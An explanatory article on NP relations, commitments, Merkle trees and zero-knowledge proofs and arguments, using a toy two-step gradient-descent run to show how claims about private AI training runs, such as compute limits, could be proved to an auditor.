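# NP relations and zero-knowledge arguments: the formal basis for proving properties of private computations such as AI training runs

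## What an NP relation is, with a training run as the example

An NP relation is a set of pairs, each made of a statement and a piece of evidence for it, such that a computer can quickly check whether the evidence fits the statement. The idea comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need, and cryptographers use it as the standard form for claims that one party wants to prove to another. It has recently been applied to the oversight of artificial intelligence, where a company may want to show a regulator or customer that it trained a model on certain data, followed a certain procedure or stayed under a limit on computation, without handing over the data or the model. Someone must first write the claim as an NP relation before a cryptographic protocol can be used to prove it, and the protocol then proves only what the relation specifies.

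### Instances, witnesses and languages

*On Defining Proofs of Knowledge* (Bellare and Goldreich, 1992) defines an NP relation by two conditions. Let R be a set of pairs (x, w) of bit strings. The first condition is that R is polynomially bounded, meaning that there is a polynomial p such that |w| ≤ p(|x|) for every pair in R, where |x| is the length of x. The second is that some algorithm decides in polynomial time whether a given pair is in R. The string x is the instance, and w is a witness for x. The language of R is the set of all instances that have at least one witness, so claiming that x is true means claiming that x is in the language.

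Factoring is a familiar example. *Verification in ML* (Kolli and Anand, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, uses the claim that a number N is the product of two large primes. In a small version, the instance is 8,633 and the witness is (89, 97). To check the witness, one multiplies the two numbers and compares the result with N. The notes describe only this step, but verifying the claim as worded also requires testing that both factors are prime, for which fast algorithms exist. The instance 8,634 is the product of three primes, 2 × 3 × 1,439, so it has no witness and is not in the language.

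"Polynomial" here means polynomial in the number of digits, not in the number's size. Multiplying two 300-digit primes by the school method takes about 90,000 single-digit multiplications. Trying every possible divisor of their 600-digit product could take around 10³⁰⁰ divisions. The difference between a number's size and how many digits it has causes trouble when the number is the length of a training run.

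### A training run with one weight

Consider a model with a single weight θ, which predicts θa for an input a. If the correct answer is b, the loss is ½(θa − b)², and its derivative with respect to θ is (θa − b)a. Gradient descent with learning rate 0.1 then has the update rule

θ_new = θ − 0.1 · (θa − b) · a.

The training run has two steps and starts with the weight at θ₀ = 0. The first step trains on the data point (1, 2). The prediction is 0 and the error is −2, so the weight moves to θ₁ = 0.2. The second step trains on the data point (2, 3). The prediction is 0.4, the error is −2.6, and the derivative is −5.2, so the weight moves to θ₂ = 0.72.

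If everything about the run is public, the claim "this rule takes 0 to 0.72 on these data" needs no witness, because anyone can redo the arithmetic. Redoing it also shows that the same claim with 0.73 at the end is false.

Even in this version, the statement must be more exact than a plain description of the run. With the data points in the opposite order, the weights are 0.6 and then 0.74, so the instance must fix the order. It must also fix the arithmetic. Two decimal places can hold every value in the toy run exactly, but real training uses floating-point numbers, whose rounding can differ between machines. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in XGBoost, a widely used library for building ensembles of decision trees. Ordinary XGBoost can give different results on different hardware and compilers, so a verifier has no unique record of the training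 to check against. The paper presents a fixed-point version that matched the original's accuracy to within 1% on its datasets.

### Commitments, and what goes on which side

Now suppose the trainer wants to keep the data and weights private. The instance is public, so it cannot contain them. It contains a commitment to them instead, because otherwise the trainer could choose data afterwards to suit the claim. To commit to a message m, the trainer draws a random string r and publishes c = Com(m; r). To open the commitment later, the trainer reveals m and r, and anyone can recompute c to check that it matches.

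A commitment is hiding if c reveals nothing about m, and binding if the trainer cannot open c as two different messages. Hiding depends on the random string. Without it, an auditor could compute the commitments to 0.00, 0.01, 0.02 and so on, compare each with c, and find the toy run's final weight on the 73rd try.

The toy relation can now take its private form. The instance contains

- a commitment C_D to the two data points in order;
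- commitments C₀ and C₂ to the start and end weights;
- the declared rule, including the learning rate 0.1, and the number of steps, 2.

The witness contains the data points (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂), the weights θ₀, θ₁ and θ₂, and the random strings behind the three commitments. The pair belongs to the relation if all of the following hold:

1. C_D, C₀ and C₂ open to the data, to θ₀ and to θ₂;
2. θ₁ = θ₀ − 0.1 · (θ₀a₁ − b₁) · a₁;
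3. θ₂ = θ₁ − 0.1 · (θ₁a₂ − b₂) · a₂.

The witness includes the middle weight θ₁ = 0.2 for convenience. A checker could recompute θ₁, but including it lets the checker test each step as a separate condition.

Published relations have the same shape. In the one that Melissaris and colleagues use, the instance is a commitment to the model and a commitment to the dataset. The witness is the model, the dataset and the two random strings. The main condition is that the training algorithm, run on the dataset, outputs the model. *Certified but Private* (2026), which concerns guarantees about finished neural networks, calls the general pattern "commit-and-prove". The public statement includes the commitment to the witness, and the prover claims to know a witness that matches the commitment and makes the statement true.

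The line between instance and witness is partly a choice. A trainer who regards the learning rate as a trade secret could move it into the witness and put a commitment to it in the instance. If the training rule itself is hidden, the relation also needs a condition on what counts as a rule, because the hidden rule could otherwise be "ignore the data and write down 0.72". *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes keeping the whole specification of the architecture and the training step private and publishing only its hash. The public checking program therefore accepts only steps composed from a fixed vocabulary of operations, such as matrix multiplication, attention and normalisation.

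The toy relation has no condition on where the data came from, so invented data points would satisfy it just as well as real ones, provided the trainer committed to them. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) explicitly excludes from its threat model a provider who freely chooses or forges the committed dataset.

### A property is one more condition

A regulator may care less about the exact steps than about some property of the run, such as whether the total computation stayed below a limit. To express this, we add the limit to the instance and add a condition to the relation that the number of operations is below it. Each step of the toy run takes five arithmetic operations: multiplying θ by a, subtracting b, multiplying by a, multiplying by 0.1, and subtracting the result from θ. Two steps take ten operations, so the run meets a public limit of 12.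 With a limit of 8, the instance has no witness, because the number of steps and the number of operations per step are fixed, whatever the data and weights are.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues express the same condition as a running counter. Each step t adds the computation used in that step to the total from step t − 1, and the total must stay at or below a maximum that the trainer published before training began. In the toy run the counter goes 0, 5, 10. Their other examples include the absence of a particular training phase, such as reinforcement learning, and a ceiling on the share of the data that a public classifier flags. The counter covers only the operations of the committed run, so it excludes any computation that the trainer did elsewhere and never committed to.

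Adding conditions this way keeps the relation an NP relation as long as each new condition can be tested in polynomial time. This restricts what one can claim. For example, one can test whether the final weight has a total loss below 2.1 on these two points by computing the loss, which is 0.8192 + 1.2168 = 2.036. A claim such as "the model is harmless" must first be replaced with a measurement that can be tested in polynomial time.

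A relation may also consist only of a measurement. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) defines such a relation for language models. The public input is the declared architecture, the objective, a set of evaluation sequences, a commitment to the released weights and a claimed score, and the witness is the weights and the intermediate values of the computation. The toy equivalent is the claim that the committed weight has loss 2.036 on two public data points. Such relations constrain the final weight but not how it was obtained, so someone who typed in 0.72 by hand would also satisfy them.

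### Committing to a long list

Separate commitments become unwieldy when the private material is a dataset of billions of entries and the auditor may want to see only one of them. A Merkle tree commits to a whole list with a single hash. Let H be a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short string, 32 bytes in the case of the common function SHA-256. The four values that the toy instance has to pin down are the data points (1, 2) and (2, 3), the start weight 0 and the end weight 0.72. Make them the four leaves of a tree:

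- hash each leaf together with its own random string, which gives h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄;
- hash these in pairs, h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄);
- hash the results once more, root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄).

The root goes into the instance in place of the three commitments. If the trainer is later willing to show the end weight but not the data, it sends the value 0.72, the random string for that leaf, and the two hashes h₃ and h₁₂. The auditor hashes the value with the random string to get h₄, combines it with h₃ to get h₃₄, combines h₁₂ with that, and compares the result with the published root. The data points stay with the trainer, and the auditor sees only a hash that depends on them.

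The trainer could open the same leaf as 0.90 for a different auditor only by finding a collision in H, meaning two different inputs with the same output. The two paths would start from different values and end in the same root, so a collision would have to occur at some level. Collisions exist because H maps infinitely many inputs to strings of fixed length, but nobody knows a feasible way to find one for a good hash function. A Merkle root is therefore binding only if the trainer's computing power is limited, although the definition of an NP relation includes no such limit.

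Opening a leaf takes one extra hash per level of the tree, so a tree with four leaves needs two hashes and one with a million leaves needs twenty. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the overhead of their design using paths of 30 levels, enough for about a billion leaves. At 32 bytes per hash, each path takes up less than a kilobyte.

### Prover, verifier and two kinds of failure

The prover, here the trainer, makes the claim, and the verifier, here the auditor, checks it. Both know the instance x, but the prover also has the witness w. After one or more messages, the verifier accepts or rejects. A protocol is complete if an honest prover with a valid witness gets accepted. The loose rounding rules in the earlier example undermine completeness because a trainer who did everything right could be rejected if its hardware rounded differently from the declared rule.

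Soundness is a protocol's protection against false instances. In the simplest protocol, the prover sends w and the verifier runs the polynomial-time check, so a false instance never passes. In most protocols of interest, the verifier makes random choices, so a cheating prover may succeed by chance. The soundness error is the greatest probability with which a cheating prover can get a false instance accepted. A proof bounds this error even for provers with unlimited computing power, while an argument bounds it only for provers with limited computing power.

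A crude check of the toy run illustrates soundness error. Suppose the trainer commits to the correct data and start weight, some middle weight, and a false end weight of 0.90. The auditor tosses a coin to pick one of the two steps and asks the trainer to open all the commitments for that step. At least one step must be wrong, since the correct rule leads to 0.72. The trainer can choose the middle weight so that only one step is wrong, and the coin then picks the correct step with probability ½. Ignoring the chance that the trainer breaks the commitments, the soundness error is therefore ½.

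If the auditor repeats the check with a fresh coin each time and rejects at the first failure, the soundness error after k rounds is (½)^k, which is below one in a million for k = 20. Kolli and Anand note that a protocol may even reject some honest provers, because if true instances pass with probability at least ⅔ and false ones with probability at most ⅓, enough independent repetitions and a majority vote make the soundness error arbitrarily small. In the toy check, though, the auditor has seen the complete witness once both sides of the coin have come up.

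### The length of the run has to appear in the instance

The length condition in the definition, |w| ≤ p(|x|), is easy to satisfy for factoring, because the factors together have about as many digits as N. It is harder to satisfy with commitments, because their length doesn't grow with the run. Three 32-byte hashes take 96 bytes whether the hidden run had two steps or two million. If the instance were only those hashes and a rule of fixed length, |x| and p(|x|) would be constant, and any run whose record was longer than p(|x|) would fall outside the relation.

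The witness still exceeds NP's length bound if the instance gives the number of steps as an ordinary binary number. A million takes twenty binary digits, and doubling the run adds one digit to the instance but doubles the witness, so the witness grows exponentially in the length of the number. *Universal Arguments and their Applications* (Barak and Goldreich, 2002) studies claims of this type. Its instance is a triple (M, x, t), with t in binary, and the claim is that the program M accepts x together with some witness within t steps. Every NP relation can be expressed in this form, but the relation that covers them all breaks the length bound. The paper points out that on some true instances the honest prover may need more time than the security definition allows cheating provers, since that definition measures time against the length of the instance.

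To fit the definition of an NP relation, the instance has to grow roughly with the length of the run. One way to ensure this is to write the number of steps in unary, so that a million steps become a string of a million marks. Another is to write the entire check into the instance as a circuit, gate by gate. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* uses this common circuit formulation, in which the prover shows that C(w) = 1 for a public circuit C. A circuit that checks every step of a run is at least as long as the run, and the witness is only the circuit's input.

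The frontier-run proposal does the same thing more naturally. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues define a public instance that lists, for every training step, a commitment to the weights and a keyed digest of the network traffic between machines. For a model with 405 billion parameters, the size of Meta's Llama 3.1, they put one snapshot of the weights at about 810 gigabytes. Over a million steps, the witness would contain 810 petabytes of weights, while the instance would contain about 64 megabytes, from two 32-byte public values per step. The witness is far larger, but both now grow in proportion to the number of steps, which is enough for a polynomial bound.

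The size of a single step also needs a bound. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues define an NP relation by its polynomial-time check, without the condition on length, and their instance includes only a hash of the architecture, which doesn't limit the model's size. To meet Bellare and Goldreich's stricter definition, one would add a public ceiling on model size, either fixed in advance or written in unary. This change in drafting wouldn't harm the proposal, but it matters because the theorems about NP relations apply only to relations that meet both conditions.

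### Why the trainer does not simply hand over the witness

Sending the witness would prove the statement with no soundness error, and sometimes it is the right choice. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* separates audits by what the verifier may see. A provider can trust an internal auditor with the training data, and some external auditors have access to it under the framework that governs their work. These auditors can inspect the data or repeat parts of the training themselves.

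An auditor who received the whole record of a training run could check every step in polynomial time, but would need computation on the same scale as the run itself. The Llama 3.1 run took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations on 16,384 GPUs, according to figures that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues take from Meta's account. Kolli and Anand remark that a customer who paid someone else to train a model may not have the hardware to repeat the training, and would otherwise have had little reason to outsource it.

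The more common obstacle is secrecy. Melissaris and colleagues observe that providers are unwilling to reveal training data or model parameters, for reasons of privacy and intellectual property. The witness of a training run consists of exactly these things, and it always contains more than the claim requires. An auditor checking only that a run stayed under its limit would also receive the model. The factoring example has the same problem, because proving that 8,633 is a product of two primes by sending 89 and 97 reveals the primes. The trainer needs a protocol that convinces the verifier but reveals nothing beyond the truth of the instance, a property cryptographers call zero knowledge.

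## Zero-knowledge proofs for every NP relation, 1985 to 1991

Until 1985, the standard formal account of an efficiently checkable proof came from NP, where the prover writes down a witness and the verifier reads and checks it. Vadhan (2007), in *The Complexity of Zero Knowledge*, describes such a proof as a static object that anyone can check by fixed rules. He points out that the reader not only learns that the statement is true but can also copy the proof to convince others.

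*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) proposed a wider account of proof. It contrasted proofs "written down in a book" with proofs "explained in class", where listeners can ask the lecturer questions at crucial points. The book's author has to answer every possible question in advance, but the lecturer only has to answer those that come up.

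### Interactive proofs

The journal version, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, gives the definition that later work builds on. A prover and a verifier share an input x, toss coins in private and take turns sending messages. The prover has unlimited computing power, while the verifier's total computing time is polynomial in |x|. The pair is an interactive proof system for a language L if it meets two conditions for every constant k and all sufficiently long x:

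- Completeness: if x is in L, the verifier accepts with probability at least 1 − |x|⁻ᵏ.
- Soundness: if x is not in L, the verifier accepts with probability at most |x|⁻ᵏ, whatever machine takes the prover's place.

The verifier does not have to trust the prover or know its program. It only has to trust its own coins.

One of their examples concerns squares in modular arithmetic. A number y is a square modulo N if some number x, called a root, has a square that leaves remainder y on division by N. Take N = 8,633, the product of two primes from the factoring example, and y = 1,367. The prover knows the root 100, since 10,000 − 8,633 = 1,367, and wants to keep it secret. One round goes as follows:

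1. The prover draws a random r that has no factor in common with N and sends s, the remainder of r². With r = 2,000, s is 2,921.
2. The verifier tosses a coin and announces the result.
3. On heads, the prover sends r, and the verifier checks that its square is s. On tails, the prover sends the remainder of 100r, here 1,441, and the verifier checks that its square equals s times y. Both sides come to 4,561.

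Now suppose that y has no root. If some s had valid answers for both heads and tails, dividing the tails answer by the heads answer would give a root of y. So every s lacks a valid answer for at least one side of the coin, and the prover fails each round with probability at least ½. After 40 rounds the soundness error is at most 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. This bound holds however much computing power the prover has, because the answer it would need does not exist.

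### The simulation definition

The verifier in this protocol ends up with a list of random-looking numbers. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced the simulator to show that the verifier learns nothing about the root from them. The verifier's view of a run consists of its own coin tosses and all the messages. A protocol is zero-knowledge if there is a simulator for every polynomial-time verifier, including one that departs from the protocol. Given a true instance x, the simulator must produce a view indistinguishable from the verifier's real view, in expected polynomial time and without interacting with the prover. The 1989 definition also gives the verifier and the simulator the same extra input, which stands for anything the verifier already knows about x.

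If a simulator exists, talking to the prover gives the verifier nothing that it could not already compute. Suppose the verifier could compute some secret from its view. It could then run the simulator and apply the same computation to the simulated view. The computation would succeed about equally often, since otherwise its success rate would distinguish the two kinds of view. The 1985 paper compares the verifier to a reporter deciding whether to telephone a police officer about a crime. The reporter has no reason to call if he can type out at home the same conversations that the call would produce, with the same probabilities.

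The simulator for the squares protocol works backwards, guessing the coin and drawing the final answer z before it computes s. It sets s to z² mod N if the guess is heads, and to z² divided by y, mod N, if the guess is tails. A simulator that guesses tails and draws 1,441 gets s = 2,921, which reproduces the exchange above without the root 100. To handle a verifier that picks its challenge by some other rule than a coin flip, the simulator runs the verifier's program on s and checks the resulting challenge against its guess. If they differ, it rewinds the program to its earlier state and tries again with a new guess. Since s is a uniformly random square under either guess, the challenge is independent of the guess, and the simulator needs two attempts per round on average.

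The conversation convinces the verifier, even though anyone can fake one, because the verifier tossed the coin itself after s arrived. The real prover has to send s before it learns the result of the toss and gets no second attempt, while the simulator chooses the answer first and discards its failures. A transcript doesn't show that the verifier tossed the coin after receiving s, so a regulator who passed its transcript to a second regulator would give the second one no reason to believe the claim. *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It* (Blum, 1986) describes the idea to mathematicians as evidence that is highly convincing, though not certain, and that gives away no information about the proof.

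The condition that a simulator must exist for every verifier excludes some protocols that look harmless. One example is a protocol for the opposite claim, that y is not a square modulo N. The verifier repeatedly sends either a random square or y times a random square, and the prover says which of the two it received. If y is not a square, a prover with enough computing power always answers correctly. If y is a square, both kinds of number have the same distribution, and the prover can only guess. An honest verifier already knows every answer, so a simulator can copy the answers from the verifier's coin flips. But Goldwasser and colleagues observed that a dishonest verifier could send 42 and learn whether 42 is a square modulo N, which nobody knows how to compute efficiently without the factors of N. They repaired the protocol with a more elaborate exchange.

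The definition of zero knowledge has three grades, which differ in who could tell a simulated view from a real one. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a judge who receives views and must decide whether they are real or simulated.

- Perfect: the two distributions are identical, so no judge can do better than guessing. The squares protocol has this grade.
- Statistical: the differences between the two probabilities of each possible view add up to less than |x|⁻ᶜ, for every constant c and all sufficiently long x. A judge with unlimited time but only polynomially many views still gains almost nothing. The repaired protocol for non-squares has this grade.
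- Computational: the distributions may be far apart, but a judge limited to circuits of polynomial size cannot make use of the difference.

Simulation also shows why the single message of an NP proof cannot be zero-knowledge for hard problems if the parties share only the instance beforehand. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson note in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that if a language has a one-message zero-knowledge proof, a randomised algorithm can decide it in polynomial time without a prover's help. The algorithm runs the simulator on x and then runs the verifier on the resulting message with fresh coins. If x is in the language, the verifier is about as likely to accept this message as a real proof. If x is not, soundness makes the verifier very likely to reject any message.

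### The three-colouring protocol

The early zero-knowledge proofs for hard problems all concerned number theory and languages for which both membership and non-membership have short proofs. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson removed this restriction in work that first appeared in 1986, with the full version following in 1991. They constructed a protocol for a graph problem and then used it for all of NP.

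A graph consists of n vertices and m edges, each of which joins two vertices. A three-colouring gives every vertex one of three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. As an NP relation, the instance is the graph and the witness is the colouring. In one round of the protocol:

1. The prover picks one of the six ways of permuting the three colours at random and recolours the whole graph accordingly.
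2. It commits to the new colour of each vertex separately, with fresh randomness, and sends the n commitments.
3. The verifier picks one of the m edges at random.
4. The prover opens the commitments at the two ends of that edge.
5. The verifier checks both openings and rejects unless they show two different colours out of the three.

Goldreich and colleagues first explain the protocol with locked boxes, one per vertex. The prover hands over all the boxes, then the keys to only two of them.

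The random permutation protects the colouring. Whatever colours the two vertices had, the six permutations turn them into the six ordered pairs of different colours, each equally often. The verifier therefore sees a random pair of different colours, which it could have drawn itself. The colours in one round are unrelated to those in the next, so the verifier cannot combine the openings to recover the colouring. In the crude check of the toy training run, by contrast, the auditor had the whole witness once both sides of the coin had come up.

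For soundness, suppose that the graph has no three-colouring. Any n values that the prover commits to must then fail on at least one edge, and the verifier picks a failing edge with probability at least 1/m. This holds in every round, whatever happened before, so the soundness error after k rounds is at most

(1 − 1/m)ᵏ.

The smallest graph without a three-colouring has four vertices and six edges, one between each pair of vertices. A cheating prover's best strategy is to give only two vertices the same colour. The verifier detects this only if it picks the edge between them, so the prover passes a round with probability 5/6. After 153 rounds, the probability of passing every round is below 2⁻⁴⁰.

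For a graph with m edges, reducing the error to 2⁻⁴⁰ requires the number of rounds k to be at least 40 · ln 2 / −ln(1 − 1/m), which is close to 27.7m when m is large. A graph with 1,000 edges needs about 27,700 rounds. Goldreich and colleagues specify m² rounds, which is a million for this graph and reduces the error to e⁻ᵐ.

### A simulator for the colouring protocol

The simulator has no colouring, so it picks one edge at random and commits to two different random colours at its ends. At every other vertex it commits to 0, which is not a colour. It then runs the verifier's program on these commitments. If the program outputs the chosen edge, the simulator opens the two colours and records the round. Otherwise it rewinds the program and starts the round again with a new edge.

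A dishonest verifier could choose its edge by examining the commitments, most of which now contain zeros where a real prover would have put colours. Goldreich and colleagues use the hiding property to show that the zeros cannot noticeably affect its choice. If they did, then changing the committed values one at a time from the simulator's list to the prover's would at some point change the verifier's behaviour noticeably with a single replacement. The verifier's program could then be used as an efficient test to distinguish commitments to different values, and the hiding property assumes that no such test exists. The verifier therefore chooses the prepared edge with probability close to 1/m, and the expected number of attempts per round is at most 2m, or 2,000 for the graph with 1,000 edges. A similar replacement argument shows that no efficient judge can tell the finished record from a real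 one.

Rewinding works because the rounds run one at a time. If the prover ran all k rounds in parallel, the simulator would have to guess k edges at once and would succeed with probability m⁻ᵏ. The paper describes two ways to cut the number of rounds to a constant, both of which make the verifier commit to all its questions before it sees any colours.

### From colouring to every NP relation

Three-colouring is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time procedure, called a reduction, can translate any NP statement into a graph that has a three-colouring exactly when the statement is true. Complexity theorists had mostly used such reductions to show that problems are hard, but Goldreich and colleagues used them to extend their protocol for three-colouring to all of NP.

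The translation starts from a circuit that checks whether (x, w) is in the relation. Three vertices joined in a triangle must take three different colours, which stand for true, false and neutral. Each wire of the circuit becomes two vertices, one for the wire's value and one for its opposite, joined to each other and to the neutral vertex, so one must take the colour for true and the other the colour for false. For each gate, a few more vertices and edges rule out any colouring in which the gate's output is wrong for its inputs. A final connection forces the circuit's output to be true. A valid three-colouring of the whole graph therefore encodes a witness that passes the check.

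The resulting theorem is that every language in NP has a zero-knowledge interactive proof if there is an encryption function that is secure even against attackers with separate, precomputed advice for each input length. Given the witness w, the honest prover can use the same translation to find the colouring in polynomial time. The verifier knows the original x as well as the graph, but this gives it no advantage, because the translation from x to the graph is easy to reverse.

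The theorem covers the toy training run. The auditor translates the instance into a graph, the trainer translates the witness into a colouring, and the two run the protocol. The same method works for a run of any length whose relation is an NP relation. If the encryption assumption holds, a trainer could therefore in principle prove any such claim to an auditor without revealing more than its truth, a result known since 1986. The theorem guarantees only that a witness exists, and showing that the trainer holds one requires a further property, knowledge soundness.

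### The cost at the size of a training run

Many polynomial-time computations are too large to run in practice. In a common version of the translation, a single AND gate becomes 14 vertices and 29 edges, and some other gates need more. With 16-bit numbers, a multiplication takes about 1,500 gates and a subtraction about 80, so the toy run's six multiplications and four subtractions take about 9,000 gates and more than 250,000 edges. Reducing the error to 2⁻⁴⁰ requires about 7 million rounds, each with more than 100,000 new commitments. The trainer would send close to a trillion commitments to prove ten arithmetic operations, and more once the gates that check the three commitments in the instance are included.

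The Llama 3.1 training run used 3.8 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Even if each operation took only one gate, which is a large underestimate, the graph would have about 10²⁷ edges and the protocol would need about 3 × 10²⁸ rounds. The auditor would have to receive a commitment for every vertex in every round, which is far more work than repeating the training.

The secrecy guarantee also weakens as the graph grows. Goldreich and colleagues define a protocol's knowledge-tightness as the ratio of the simulator's running time to the verifier's. For three-colouring this ratio is m, the number of edges, so whatever a verifier gets from the protocol in an hour, it could have computed alone in about m hours. This guarantee is meaningful for a graph with 1,000 edges but nearly meaningless for one with 10²⁷, although that does not show that the protocol would leak anything.

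The 1991 paper mentions more efficient protocols than the three-colouring one, due to several cryptographers. Their number of rounds grows only slightly faster than a logarithm, their tightness stays constant, and the best of them work directly on circuits. These protocols need far fewer rounds, but the prover still commits to every value in the computation, so the messages are at least as long as the record of the run.

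### What the protocol rests on

The encryption function in the theorem serves as a commitment. Goldreich and colleagues require that no two different messages can produce the same ciphertext, so the prover's n ciphertexts fix the colours. Even a prover with unlimited computing power cannot open them a second way, so the bound (1 − 1/m)ᵏ still applies and the protocol is a proof in the strict sense. Statistically binding commitments, which have a negligible chance of a double opening, are enough for this. Vadhan notes that they can be built from one-way functions. A one-way function is quick to compute, but finding an input that produces a typical output is infeasible. The existence of such functions is unproven, but it is the most basic assumption in complexity-based cryptography.

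Secrecy holds only against a verifier with limited computing time. Each ciphertext determines its colour, so a verifier with unlimited time could try every random string until it found the one the prover used. Decrypting a single round this way would reveal the complete colouring with the colours renamed. Since the verifier knows which vertices stand for true, false and neutral, it could then undo the renaming and recover the witness.

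A trainer's data and weights therefore stay secret only as long as the encryption holds. An auditor could store the messages and attack them decades later with better algorithms or hardware. A trainer could cheat only during the protocol, and no amount of computing power would raise its chance of success above the bound.

No commitment can protect both sides unconditionally. If a commitment reveals nothing even to a receiver with unlimited computing power, it must be consistent with more than one message, and a sender with unlimited computing power can find a second opening. A different protocol is unlikely to provide unconditional protection to both sides for all of NP. Goldwasser and colleagues cite results showing that a perfect or statistical zero-knowledge proof for any NP-complete language would collapse the polynomial-time hierarchy, a series of complexity classes above NP that most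 complexity theorists believe does not collapse. The three-colouring protocol can instead use perfectly hiding commitments, which keep the colouring secret from any verifier permanently, but soundness then depends on the prover having limited computing power.

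## Arguments: soundness against bounded provers, 1986 to 2009

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff gave their prover unlimited computing power, which no real trainer has. In 1986 David Chaum, and independently Gilles Brassard and Claude Crepeau, studied what becomes possible when the prover's power is limited. Chaum limited the prover but not the verifier, because he wanted the prover's secrets to be safe from any amount of computation. Brassard and Crepeau gave both sides "reasonable" computing power. *Minimum Disclosure Proofs of Knowledge* (Brassard, Chaum and Crepeau, 1988) combined the two approaches. In its main protocol, the prover's secret is permanently safe from every verifier, and the prover cannot cheat unless it solves a hard problem in number theory while the protocol is running.

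### The two soundness conditions

The name "argument" for such protocols comes from *Sorting out zero-knowledge* (Brassard and Crepeau, 1990), which applies it to any protocol where the verifier's confidence must ultimately rest on an assumption. Brassard and Crepeau objected strongly to the name "pseudo-proofs", which other researchers had been using. Their definition also allows physical assumptions, such as two provers being unable to communicate during the protocol. Later researchers mostly use the word only when the assumption is a limit on the prover's computing power.

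Let L be the language of an NP relation and V a polynomial-time verifier. In the protocols of interest here, an honest prover with a witness runs in polynomial time, and V accepts it with probability close to 1. The soundness conditions are:

- Proof: for every x outside L and every prover P*, whatever its computing power, V accepts with probability at most ε(|x|).
- Argument: for every polynomial-time prover P* and every x outside L, V accepts with probability at most ε(|x|).

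Here ε is negligible, meaning that for every constant c, ε(n) is below 1/nᶜ once n is large enough. In an argument, ε may depend on P*. Any proof whose honest prover is efficient also satisfies the condition for arguments, so calling a protocol an argument usually means it satisfies only that condition.

In an argument, convincing answers to false claims can exist, but a cheating prover cannot find them in time. In the squares protocol, the answer a cheating prover needed did not exist. As Brassard and Crepeau point out, limiting the prover's time is not enough to build an argument with current knowledge. The designer also needs a problem that nobody can solve within the limit, and none of the usual candidates has been proven hard.

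### Pedersen commitments

To get unconditional secrecy, the designer replaces the commitment. The standard example is the Pedersen commitment, named after the cryptographer Torben Pedersen. It uses a group with a prime number q of elements, and two public elements g and h, neither equal to 1. To commit to a number m from 0 to q − 1, the prover draws a random r from the same range and publishes

c = g^m h^r.

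Brassard and colleagues had already described a version for single bits.

The powers of 2 modulo 23 form a group small enough to work with by hand. They repeat after the 11 values 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6 and 12, so exponents can be reduced modulo 11. Let g = 2 and h = 8. The commitment to m = 4 with r = 5 is c = 2⁴ · 8⁵ modulo 23. Both factors equal 16 modulo 23, and 16 · 16 = 256 leaves remainder 3, so c = 3.

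Since 8 = 2³, the commitment to m with randomness r is 2^(m + 3r). It equals 3, which is 2⁸, whenever m + 3r leaves remainder 8 on division by 11. Each message has exactly one r that achieves this:

| m | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 10 | 6 | 2 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 7 | 3 |

The prover chose r at random, so every message had the same probability, 1/11, of producing the commitment 3. The commitment is perfectly hiding because someone who sees the 3 learns nothing about m, even with the whole table.

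It is binding only for a prover that does not know how h relates to g. A prover who knows that h = g³ can open the commitment to 4 as m = 1 with r = 6. The check succeeds, because 8⁶ leaves remainder 13, and 2 · 13 = 26 leaves remainder 3. Conversely, anyone who can open a commitment as both (m, r) and (m′, r′) can compute the exponent as

(m − m′) / (r′ − r) modulo q,

which here is (4 − 1)/(6 − 5) = 3. Opening a Pedersen commitment in two ways is therefore as hard as finding the exponent that turns g into h, known as the discrete logarithm of h. In the toy group this takes at most ten guesses. In well-chosen groups with about 2²⁵⁶ elements, the best known methods for ordinary computers need about 2¹²⁸ steps, though a large enough quantum computer could do it quickly.

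The prover must not choose h itself, because it could pick the exponent first. In the protocol of Brassard and colleagues, the verifier supplies the corresponding element and the prover checks the group. Without this check, a verifier could send h = 1, receive g^m, and compute m in a small group. In the toy group, the prover needs to check only that h is not 1 and that h¹¹ = 1. If both conditions hold, no value of h helps the verifier learn m. A verifier who knows the exponent can open its own commitments in two ways, but still cannot tell which opening the prover intends.

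If the three-colouring protocol uses these commitments, a prover who knows the exponent can pass without a colouring. For the earlier four-vertex graph, which has no three-colouring, the prover commits to arbitrary numbers, waits for the verifier to name an edge, and opens the commitments at that edge's two ends as different colours. The prover passes all 153 rounds with certainty, whereas with statistically binding commitments the chance was below 2⁻⁴⁰.

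### A protocol that works on circuits

Brassard and colleagues did not translate statements into graphs. Their protocol works directly on a Boolean circuit that checks the witness. Each gate with two inputs has a truth table with four rows and three columns, one for each input and one for the output. In every round, the prover scrambles the tables by putting the rows of each table in random order. It also tosses a coin for each wire to decide whether to exchange 0 and 1 wherever that wire appears, except at the circuit's final output. It then commits to every entry, and the verifier picks one of two challenges at random:

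- Show the scrambling. The prover opens every entry and reveals its coin tosses, and the verifier checks that the tables belong to the agreed circuit.
- Show the computation. In each table, the prover opens only the row that its witness uses. The verifier checks that each wire has the same value in every table and that the circuit outputs 1.

Suppose an AND gate's inputs under the witness are 1 and 0, so the gate uses the row (1, 0, 0). If the coin flips swap 0 and 1 on the first input and on the output, the prover opens (0, 0, 1). Since the coin flips are random and secret, the opened bits are random too, except for the circuit's final output. A verifier could produce such rows, or a scrambled set of tables, on its own. It would learn something only if it saw both for the same scrambling, which the prover never allows. The unopened commitments reveal nothing, so the protocol is perfect zero-knowledge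 when the rounds run one after another.

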